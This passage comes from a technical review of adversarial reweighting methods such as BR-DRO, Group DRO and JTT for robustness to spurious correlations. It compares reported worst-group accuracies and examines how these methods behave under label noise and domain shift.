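*Early stopping* ends training before the margins become very large, and an l2 penalty on the learner keeps them from growing indefinitely. In the table above, either could keep *a* near 2, where the extra weight still moves the boundary. This is why Group DRO needed a strong l2 penalty to help on CelebA in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also relies on regularisation and early stopping.

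Applying weights to a network that has already fitted its training data is less promising. In seven of nine cases, Delzer and Bender's uncorrected networks classified every training image correctly, yet their worst-group test accuracy was between 1% and 42%. Delzer and Bender then retrained only the last layer of each network on a subset with the same number of images from each group. In most cases, the network already classified that subset perfectly, so the loss was close to zero and the layer barely changed. On synthetic images of squares, average accuracy across groups rose only from 51.1% to 52.1%. On Follicles, the network got 18.4% of the subset wrong before retraining, and retraining raised test accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%. But this subset had 93 images per group instead of eight, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

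Group DRO updated all the layers and used a strong l2 penalty, but still often took hundreds of passes through the data. It raised worst-group accuracy on the squares from 1.8% to 50.3%, but only from 38.2% to 39.4% on one version of CelebA. It seems better to start the adversary while the learner still makes training errors, or to restart from an earlier checkpoint.

Both remedies add settings to tune. A developer who stops training when average validation accuracy peaks may stop before the rare groups have improved, but using worst-group accuracy instead requires group labels again. Preserving the effect of the weights helps only if the weights are good, since a regularised learner will also follow an adversary that emphasises the wrong examples.

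Another option is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that earlier demonstrations that the effect of the weights fades all used losses with exponential tails. A loss that falls more slowly, like the one in the last column of the table, can preserve the effect even when the learner fits every example. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* suggests that such a loss might improve the method, because the adversary gets better at identifying the minority late in training, when weights have little effect under the usual loss.

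### Checking what the adversary emphasises

If some examples have group labels, the most direct check is whether the adversary gives high weights to the minority group. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* did this for Waterbirds and CelebA, using the 10% of training examples with the highest weights. *Precision* is the share of these examples that belong to the minority group, and *recall* is the share of the minority group that appears among them. BR-DRO had higher precision than CVaR DRO throughout training. A stronger bottleneck penalty improved both measures, while a weak one gave results close to CVaR DRO's. Late in training, BR-DRO had higher precision than JTT and about the same recall.

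The size of the minority limits these scores, so a low precision may still be close to the best possible. In Waterbirds, the two groups whose background does not match the bird make up 5% of the training images. Even if all of them are in the top 10%, precision is 50%, while a random choice would give 5%. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training portraits, so the highest possible precision for that group is 8.5%.

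When methods select a fixed top 10% of examples, precision equals recall times the minority's share of the data, divided by 10%. Precision and recall can therefore rank methods differently only if the methods select different numbers of examples. JTT's lower precision at a similar recall suggests that it gave extra weight to a larger set, which included more majority examples.

Precision and recall also depend only on the order of the weights. An adversary could rank every minority example first but give them weights of 0.51 and all the others 0.50, which would hardly affect the learner. A measure of how uneven the weights are is the *effective sample size*,

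$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and falls as the weight concentrates on fewer examples, but it doesn't measure whether those examples have anything in common. In the earlier example with 1,000 bird images, CVaR DRO put all its weight on 50 unrelated hard images, for an effective sample size of 50. The adversary given only the background emphasised the 40 images on water, for an effective sample size of 62.

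The following table lists common problems and ways to investigate them.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are nearly equal | The penalty is too strong, or the learner already fits all the training data | Compute the effective sample size and the training loss, then try a lower β or an earlier checkpoint |
| High weights fall on scattered examples | The penalty is too weak, or many labels are wrong | Look at the 100 examples with the highest weights, and test whether a small decision tree can predict the weights from readable attributes |
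| Weights or losses jump between updates | The adversary learns too fast, batches are too small, or a few outliers have very high losses | Compare each example's weight in successive passes through the data, then lower the adversary's learning rate and repeat with another random seed |
| Average accuracy falls | The learner is guarding against irrelevant shifts, memorising wrong labels, or giving up accuracy on common groups for a rare one | Compare accuracy with ERM group by group, and raise β if no important group has improved |

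Some loss of average accuracy is normal when a method moves weight to rare groups. On CelebA, tuned BR-DRO with a bottleneck is 8.7 points less accurate on average than ERM, but much more accurate on the worst group. A drop in average accuracy is a bad sign mainly when accuracy on the worst group does not improve.

When the weights are scattered, a further check is to apply the trained adversary to validation data that neither player has seen. If the weighted loss is well above the average loss on the training data but not on the validation data, the adversary has probably memorised individual training examples. The difference between this excess on the training data and on the validation data is a direct but noisy estimate of the kind of error that the theory can bound only loosely. The check cannot rule out label noise, because an adversary that has learned to emphasise examples whose label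 disagrees with the learner's prediction will also emphasise mislabelled examples in new data. Only inspecting the labels will reveal this problem.

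## Measuring the effect on rare groups, mislabelled data and new domains

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* tests its limited adversary on the five datasets described at the start, and adds wrong labels to two of them. BR-DRO does much better than unrestricted DRO on rare groups, and about as well as JTT. On new domains, it does no better than ERM. It handles wrong labels better than competing methods, though probably not for the reason the paper gives.

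### Rare groups

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard errors over five training runs. Every method used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for comments. LfF (Learning from Failure), like JTT, uses training losses to find likely minority examples. Label balancing gives every class the same total weight and uses no other information.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
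|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0 ± 0.4 | 46.9 ± 1.0 | 57.2 ± 0.9 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.5 ± 0.4 | 64.7 ± 0.6 | 60.2 ± 0.8 |
| LfF | 77.6 ± 0.5 | 77.4 ± 0.7 | 58.9 ± 1.1 |
| Label balancing | 85.8 ± 0.5 | 80.4 ± 0.3 | 67.7 ± 0.7 |
| JTT | 86.6 ± 0.4 | 81.3 ± 0.5 | 69.4 ± 0.8 |
| BR-DRO, bottleneck | 86.3 ± 0.3 | 80.9 ± 0.4 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| BR-DRO, l2 penalty | 86.4 ± 0.3 | 80.4 ± 0.6 | 68.9 ± 0.7 |
| Group DRO | 91.1 ± 0.3 | 88.4 ± 0.6 | 70.0 ± 0.5 |

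CVaR DRO doesn't limit the features its adversary can use, and Group DRO is given the groups, so the gap between their results shows how much a good limit could improve on CVaR DRO. The next table gives the share of that gap each method closes.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from CVaR DRO to Group DRO, in points | 15.6 | 23.7 | 9.8 |
| Covered by the better BR-DRO version | 70% | 68% | 89% |
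| Covered by JTT | 71% | 70% | 94% |
| Covered by label balancing | 66% | 66% | 77% |

BR-DRO recovers a large part of the gap to Group DRO, as the paper's main text says. The abstract's claim that it "matches the performance of Group DRO" is less accurate. The two methods differ by 1.1 points on CivilComments, which could be due to chance, but by 4.7 points on Waterbirds and 7.5 on CelebA, both at least ten times the standard error of the difference.

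JTT scores 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than BR-DRO on all three datasets, but these differences are smaller than their standard errors, so the two methods perform about equally well. BR-DRO also performs about as well as BPA, which clusters the learner's features and adjusts one weight per cluster. BPA reached 85.2% on Waterbirds and 81.7% on CelebA, while George, an earlier clustering method, reached 77.3% and 64.9%.

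Label balancing, which has no adversary and ignores the background, comes within 0.6 points of BR-DRO on the two image datasets and within 1.2 on CivilComments. Part of BR-DRO's gain may therefore come from rebalancing the classes, which its adversary can do without a penalty. BR-DRO finds minority examples better than CVaR DRO does, but this improves accuracy only slightly beyond what label balancing achieves.

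The effect on average accuracy varies by dataset. On CelebA, the bottleneck version of BR-DRO beats CVaR DRO on both measures, with an average of 86.7% against 82.2%, as one would expect if CVaR DRO optimizes for shifts that never occur. Group DRO's average is higher still, at 92.3%. On Waterbirds, BR-DRO's average accuracy is about two points lower than CVaR DRO's (94.1% against 96.3%).

The standard errors also leave out the sampling error from the test set, because they measure only how much results change when the same method is retrained. The CelebA test set has 19,962 portraits, according to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026). If blond men are as rare there as in the training set, it contains about 170 of them, and an accuracy of 81% on 170 images has a sampling error of about 3 points. All methods are tested on the same images, so part of this error cancels when they are compared, but differences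 of half a point still mean very little.

ARL, the linear adversary for tables of personal data, gives a second view of rare groups. Lahoti and colleagues report the AUC for the smallest demographic group in each dataset:

| Dataset | ERM | Unrestricted DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.875 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| LSAC | 0.824 | 0.729 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS | 0.774 | 0.704 | 0.785 |

On Adult, the unrestricted adversary already achieves most of the improvement. On the other two datasets it does serious harm, while ARL stays about a point above ERM. Lahoti and colleagues also varied the share of women in the Adult training data while keeping its size fixed. ARL gave a higher AUC for women than ERM or unrestricted DRO at every share they tried.

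### Groups that combine two identities

The usual test on CivilComments uses 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* adds groups for every pair of identities, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians. The 28 pairs and two labels give 56 new groups, for a total of 72. The models were not retrained for this test, and Group DRO had been trained with only the original 16 groups.

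| Method | Worst of 16 groups | Worst of 72 groups | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.2 | 52.8 | −4.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 60.2 | 56.5 | −3.7 |
| Label balancing | 67.7 | 61.9 | −5.8 |
| JTT | 69.4 | 60.5 | −8.9 |
| BR-DRO, bottleneck | 68.7 | 62.9 | −5.8 |
| BR-DRO, l2 penalty | 68.9 | 62.5 | −6.4 |
| Group DRO | 70.0 | 63.0 | −7.0 |

No score can rise, because the 72 groups include the original 16. Small groups also produce low scores by chance, as in the earlier example of an adversary choosing among 1,000 groups.

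This is BR-DRO's best result relative to other methods. It matches Group DRO and beats JTT by 2.4 points, about twice the standard error of that difference. The reason may be that Group DRO improves performance on the groups it is given but not on the subgroups within them, while BR-DRO doesn't rely on predefined groups. But label balancing doesn't rely on them either and scores only one point lower, which weakens this explanation.

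### New domains

The FMoW test set contains satellite images from later years than the training data, and the Camelyon17 test set contains tissue images from a hospital that is not in the training data. For both, the paper tuned its settings on validation data from outside the training distribution.

| Method | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region | Camelyon17, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.3 ± 0.1 | 32.4 ± 0.3 | 70.6 ± 1.6 |
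| CVaR DRO | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 31.0 ± 0.3 | 66.8 ± 1.3 |
| JTT | 52.1 ± 0.1 | 31.8 ± 0.2 | 66.3 ± 1.3 |
| Label balancing | 50.8 ± 0.1 | 30.9 ± 0.2 | 69.9 ± 1.3 |
| Group DRO | 51.9 ± 0.2 | 30.4 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.9 |
| BR-DRO, bottleneck | 52.0 ± 0.2 | 31.8 ± 0.2 | 70.4 ± 1.5 |
| BR-DRO, l2 penalty | 53.1 ± 0.1 | 32.3 ± 0.2 | 71.2 ± 1.0 |

Neither version of BR-DRO improves on ERM for FMoW. On Camelyon17, the l2 version is 0.6 points ahead, but the standard error of that difference is 1.9. The limit helps by avoiding most of the harm that other weighting methods cause. The l2 version beats CVaR DRO by 1.6 points on average and 1.3 in the worst region on FMoW, and by 4.4 points on Camelyon17.

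*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* suggests that simple hidden groups may partly define the new domains. A simpler explanation is that the penalty keeps the weights nearly equal, so training stays close to ERM. Group DRO's results fit the second explanation better, because even with group labels it scores two points below ERM on the worst region of FMoW. Choosing better groups therefore does not seem to help on these datasets.

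In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), removing the rare groups from the Waterbirds training set, so that every image had a matching background, lowered Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 82.2% to 27.6% and its average accuracy from 94.8% to 65.3%. The remaining groups coincide with the labels, so the adversary can only change the weight on each label. Background swapping changes the images instead, which can supply the missing combinations of bird and background.

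Reweighting sometimes helps in this situation. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) also used a version of Waterbirds without exceptions, where worst-group accuracy was 46.4% for ERM, 58.0% for CVaR DRO and 61.5% for LfF. Perhaps some backgrounds, such as shorelines, are ambiguous, and giving those images extra weight pushes the learner towards the bird. The spread of 6.9 points between ERM runs makes the size of the gain uncertain.

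A shift can also happen within a rare group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority groups, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. An adversary limited to the label and the background cannot prepare a learner for such a change. The paper's method lets the adversary shift weight both between and within groups.

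### Experiments with wrong labels

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* first tests label noise on synthetic data. Each example has a core feature centred on +1 or −1 according to its true label, a spurious feature that usually has the same sign, and many noise features. Some labels are flipped at random. JTT gave extra weight mainly to the mislabelled examples, and its learner used the noise features to memorise them. BR-DRO with an l1 penalty gave extra weight only to the true minority, and its learner recovered the core feature.

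The paper's explanation that no sparse rule can separate the mislabelled points cannot be the whole explanation. An example with a true label of −1 and a recorded label of +1 still has a core value near −1. Since the adversary has a separate rule for each label, a single coefficient on the core value would identify such examples. The result may depend on how widely the core values vary, or on which feature the learner picks up first.

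The paper then flips various fractions of the training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. BR-DRO achieves clearly higher worst-group accuracy than ERM, JTT and CVaR DRO on both datasets, except that JTT matches it when no labels are flipped. The comparison omits label balancing, which would have been a useful control because its weights do not depend on the loss, so it cannot give mislabelled examples extra weight for having a high loss.

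Michel and colleagues ran a similar test of RP-DRO, whose adversary is a neural network, on the film reviews with the added word. They replaced each training label with a random one at a probability they varied from 0 to 0.5. At a probability of 0.1, the average accuracy of the unrestricted methods fell from about 85% to 65%, while RP-DRO lost only about 5 points. Accuracy in every group moved quickly towards 50%, the level expected from guessing, under the unrestricted methods, whereas under RP-DRO all groups declined together and much more slowly.

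The test has no ERM baseline, so it shows that RP-DRO tolerates noise better than unrestricted DRO but not whether it does better than training without an adversary. Each method ran with only one setting. All methods also fell to chance accuracy when labels were randomly replaced with probability 0.5. This is odd for two classes, because half of the replacements should be correct, leaving three quarters of the labels right. A complete collapse would be less surprising if the experiment had flipped half the labels instead.

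ARL gives the least favourable result. Lahoti and colleagues flipped a growing share of the Adult training labels and measured the AUC for women on test data with the original labels, repeating the experiment ten times. ARL and unrestricted DRO both got worse and were nearly equal until 20% of the labels were wrong, after which DRO dropped sharply. They conclude that neither method can distinguish a mistake on a correct label from a mistake on a wrong one. If simple rules could not pick out noise, ARL should have withstood it much better, because its adversary is linear.

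The 20% threshold probably comes from the weights. DRO was set to protect any fifth of the data, so it could give a weight of 5 to a fifth of the examples and a weight of 0 to the rest. Once a fifth of the labels are wrong, the adversary can train the learner only on those examples. ARL never gives an example a weight below 1. On the original Adult data, its weights clustered near 1 and 4, so the correct labels kept substantial influence.

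### Can a simple rule pick out wrong labels?

A limited adversary can raise the weight of randomly mislabelled examples without memorising them. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* argues that it would have to memorise them because they share no simple feature, but they can share one within a recorded label. Most waterbirds have water behind them, so a waterbird mislabelled as a landbird usually does too. Among images labelled "landbird", a water background also identifies the true minority, which is real landbirds on water. A rule that raises the weight of this minority by its label and background therefore raises the weight of the mislabelled waterbirds too.

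Suppose 10% of the Waterbirds training labels are flipped at random. Among the images with water backgrounds, about 165 landbirds keep their correct label and about 105 waterbirds are mislabelled "landbird". Mislabelled images then make up 39% of the "landbird" images on water, but only 3% of all "landbird" images.

The problem is far worse for waterbirds on land, the rarest group, because about 3,500 landbirds on land can contaminate it. The last column is explained below.

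| Labels flipped | Waterbirds on land with the right label | Landbirds on land labelled "waterbird" | Share of wrong labels in this set | Weight ratio at which wrong labels win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 | 35 | 39% | 99 |
| 5% | 53 | 175 | 77% | 19 |
| 10% | 50 | 350 | 87% | 9 |
| 20% | 45 | 700 | 94% | 4 |

Mislabelled images outnumber the true waterbirds on land once about 1.6% of labels are flipped. The adversary needs only a simple rule that selects images with a high average loss. Mislabelled images help raise that average, so the rule doesn't have to separate them from the true waterbirds on land. The same should happen in CelebA, where the training set contains far more dark-haired men than blond ones.

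Waterbirds may already contain label errors, since *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* also reports results on a version with corrected labels.

BR-DRO's adversary could do better than a background rule because it can detect when the learner's prediction differs from the label. Simplicity therefore does not explain why BR-DRO did well on noisy data.

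### A more likely explanation

Giving weight to wrong labels does not always do harm. With 10% noise, nine out of ten images that show a landbird on land still have the right label. A learner that can recognise the bird should go on predicting "landbird" as long as the wrongly labelled images count less than nine times as much as the rest. For a noise rate ν, the wrong labels win when the ratio of the weights exceeds

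$$\frac{1-\nu}{\nu},$$

which gives the last column of the table. Below that ratio, extra weight on images labelled "waterbird" with a land background can still help the 50 real ones, because it weakens the link between land and landbirds.

BR-DRO's weights may stay below this ratio because it penalizes strong distinctions heavily. In the earlier example, a code with a penalty of 0.23 raised an image's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, a ratio of 1.8. Label balancing would also stay below the ratio, since with 10% of labels flipped it gives images labelled "waterbird" about 2.5 times the weight of the others.

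The competing methods can give mislabelled images much more weight. CVaR DRO with α = 5% gives a weight of 20 to the roughly 240 images with the highest losses and ignores the rest. Flipping 10% of the labels creates about 480 wrong ones, so if these have the highest losses, every image the learner trains on is mislabelled. JTT repeatedly includes the images its first model misclassified. If it repeats them more than about nine times, the wrong labels can outnumber the right ones for any kind of bird on any background.

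This explanation also fits the other experiments. RP-DRO's adversary is as large as its learner, so its tolerance of noise cannot come from a small adversary, but its KL penalty discourages uneven weights. ARL gives every example some weight, and it avoided the sharp drop seen with DRO. If the explanation is right, BR-DRO should raise the average weight of mislabelled images, but only by a modest factor, and it should begin to fail as noise lowers the critical ratio. Nobody seems to have checked these predictions.

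A developer with noisy labels should monitor the size of the weights as well as the simplicity of the rule. Capping the ratio between the highest and lowest weights would give some protection whatever features the adversary uses. With an estimated noise rate of 10%, the cap would have to be well below nine.

### Errors concentrated in rare groups

Real labelling mistakes are often more common in unusual cases. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies label noise that affects only the minority groups. It finds that even a method designed to handle both label noise and spurious correlations gets substantially worse, although the overall error rate remains moderate.

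Suppose 30% of the labels in the two minority groups of Waterbirds are wrong and all others are right. About 17 waterbirds on land are then labelled as landbirds, alongside some 3,500 real landbirds on land, and about 55 landbirds on water are labelled as waterbirds. The background now agrees with the recorded label in 96.5% of the images instead of 95%, so the spurious feature looks more reliable than it is. A learner that relies on the background predicts these wrong labels, so its loss on them is low. An adversary that upweights high-loss examples, limited or not, will therefore give them no extra weight. The mislabelling does its damage by shrinking the rarest group, waterbirds on land, from 56 correctly labelled images to 39.

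The method of Jo and colleagues, called POTER, does not use the loss at all. It starts from a small validation set with correct labels and known groups and builds a reference distribution in which the rare groups are common. It then computes the cheapest way of moving the training images onto the reference images, where moving an image costs more the further apart the two are in a pretrained network's features. This calculation, known as optimal transport, gives each training image a number $f_i$ that says how much extra weight on that image would raise the total cost. The training weights are proportional to

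$$w_i^0\, e^{-f_i/\tau},$$

where $w_i^0$ is a starting weight and a lower τ makes the weights more uneven. An image that resembles the reference images gets a high weight. Ordinary training with these weights follows, and no adversary revises them.

Jo and colleagues report that POTER substantially outperforms earlier methods under both uniform and concentrated noise. However, it may still fail on the mislabelled waterbird. POTER compares training images only with reference images that have the same recorded label, so it compares a waterbird wrongly labelled "landbird" with landbirds, many of them on water. If the pretrained features mostly record the background, the image will match well and get a high weight. POTER avoids this only if the features also distinguish the birds. One advantage over BR-DRO is that the pretrained network has not been fitted to the wrong labels.

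### Independent comparisons

The BR-DRO figures date from 2023, and independent tests of the method are hard to find. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) uses BR-DRO as a baseline, with and without group labels for model selection, but it shares authors with the BR-DRO paper. Delzer and Bender did not test BR-DRO in their 2026 reproducibility study. They point to several independent benchmarks of other methods, which had mixed results. In some of them, ERM equals or beats the methods meant to improve on it.

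The same method often scores very differently in different papers, so their results cannot be compared directly. The following worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds all come from separate training runs.

| Source | ERM | CVaR DRO | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | 68.3 | 44.7 | 85.6 |
| *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* | 71.0 | 75.5 | 91.1 |
| *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* | 64.9 | 73.1 | – |
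| *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* | – | – | 82.2 |

The 2025 result for CVaR DRO is close to the BR-DRO paper's, which suggests that the paper did not understate its main baseline's performance. But Group DRO's results vary by 9 points, about twice its lead over BR-DRO. BR-DRO's 86.4% would appear to beat Group DRO if compared with the 2026 result, but Group DRO did better when both ran under the same conditions.

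Agreement between papers can also be misleading. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) and *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) both list 91.4% for Group DRO on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but both took the figures from earlier publications, so neither paper independently confirms them.

Much of the remaining variation comes from how each study selects its models. Michel and colleagues selected models without group labels, except for Group DRO. They saved copies of the learner and the adversary throughout training, then chose the learner with the lowest weighted validation error under the worst saved adversary. They excluded any adversary whose weights had a KL divergence from uniform above log 10, the value for putting all the weight on a tenth of the data. Unlike average accuracy, this criterion can favour a learner that does well on a rare group,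 provided that a saved adversary gives that group extra weight.

*Peel, Don't Whack* applies an even simpler rule. It trains methods that don't use group labels for a fixed number of passes and reports the final model, so no labels can influence model selection. It compares ERM with four other methods of this kind, but not with BR-DRO, RP-DRO or ARL.

### Where limited adversaries stand

Sorting results by the group labels they depend on is fairer than ranking them all together. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), in the table below, retrains the last layer on group-balanced data, a method Delzer and Bender also tested. The method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* corrects a trained network at inference time without changing its parameters. The figures are worst-group accuracies from several papers, so small differences between them are unreliable.

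| Group labels used | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | BR-DRO, bottleneck | 69.3 | 52.4 |
| None | BR-DRO, l2 penalty | 68.9 | 55.8 |
| None | RP-DRO | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| None | LfF, 2025 test | 79.1 | – |
| None | Correction of a finished network, 2026 | 63.8 | 53.8 |
| Validation set | BR-DRO, bottleneck | 86.3 | 80.9 |
| Validation set | JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Validation set | DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 |
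| Training and validation sets | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 |

Among methods that use validation labels, DFR scores about 7 points higher than BR-DRO on both datasets and about the same as Group DRO. DFR trains on those labels, which appears to work better than using them only to choose settings, as BR-DRO does. However, DFR needs enough labelled examples from every group. BR-DRO might need fewer, since it reached 86.1% on Waterbirds with only a tenth of the minority labels, but none of these papers compares the two methods with so few labels.

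Without any group labels, no method is clearly best in this evidence. LfF's 79.1% on Waterbirds is higher than any limited adversary's result, but *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* measured only 48.6% for LfF when selecting settings by average validation accuracy. On CelebA, the limited adversaries score close to the 2026 correction method, which started with a network at 43.4% and needed no retraining. All of these CelebA results are more than 30 points below Group DRO.
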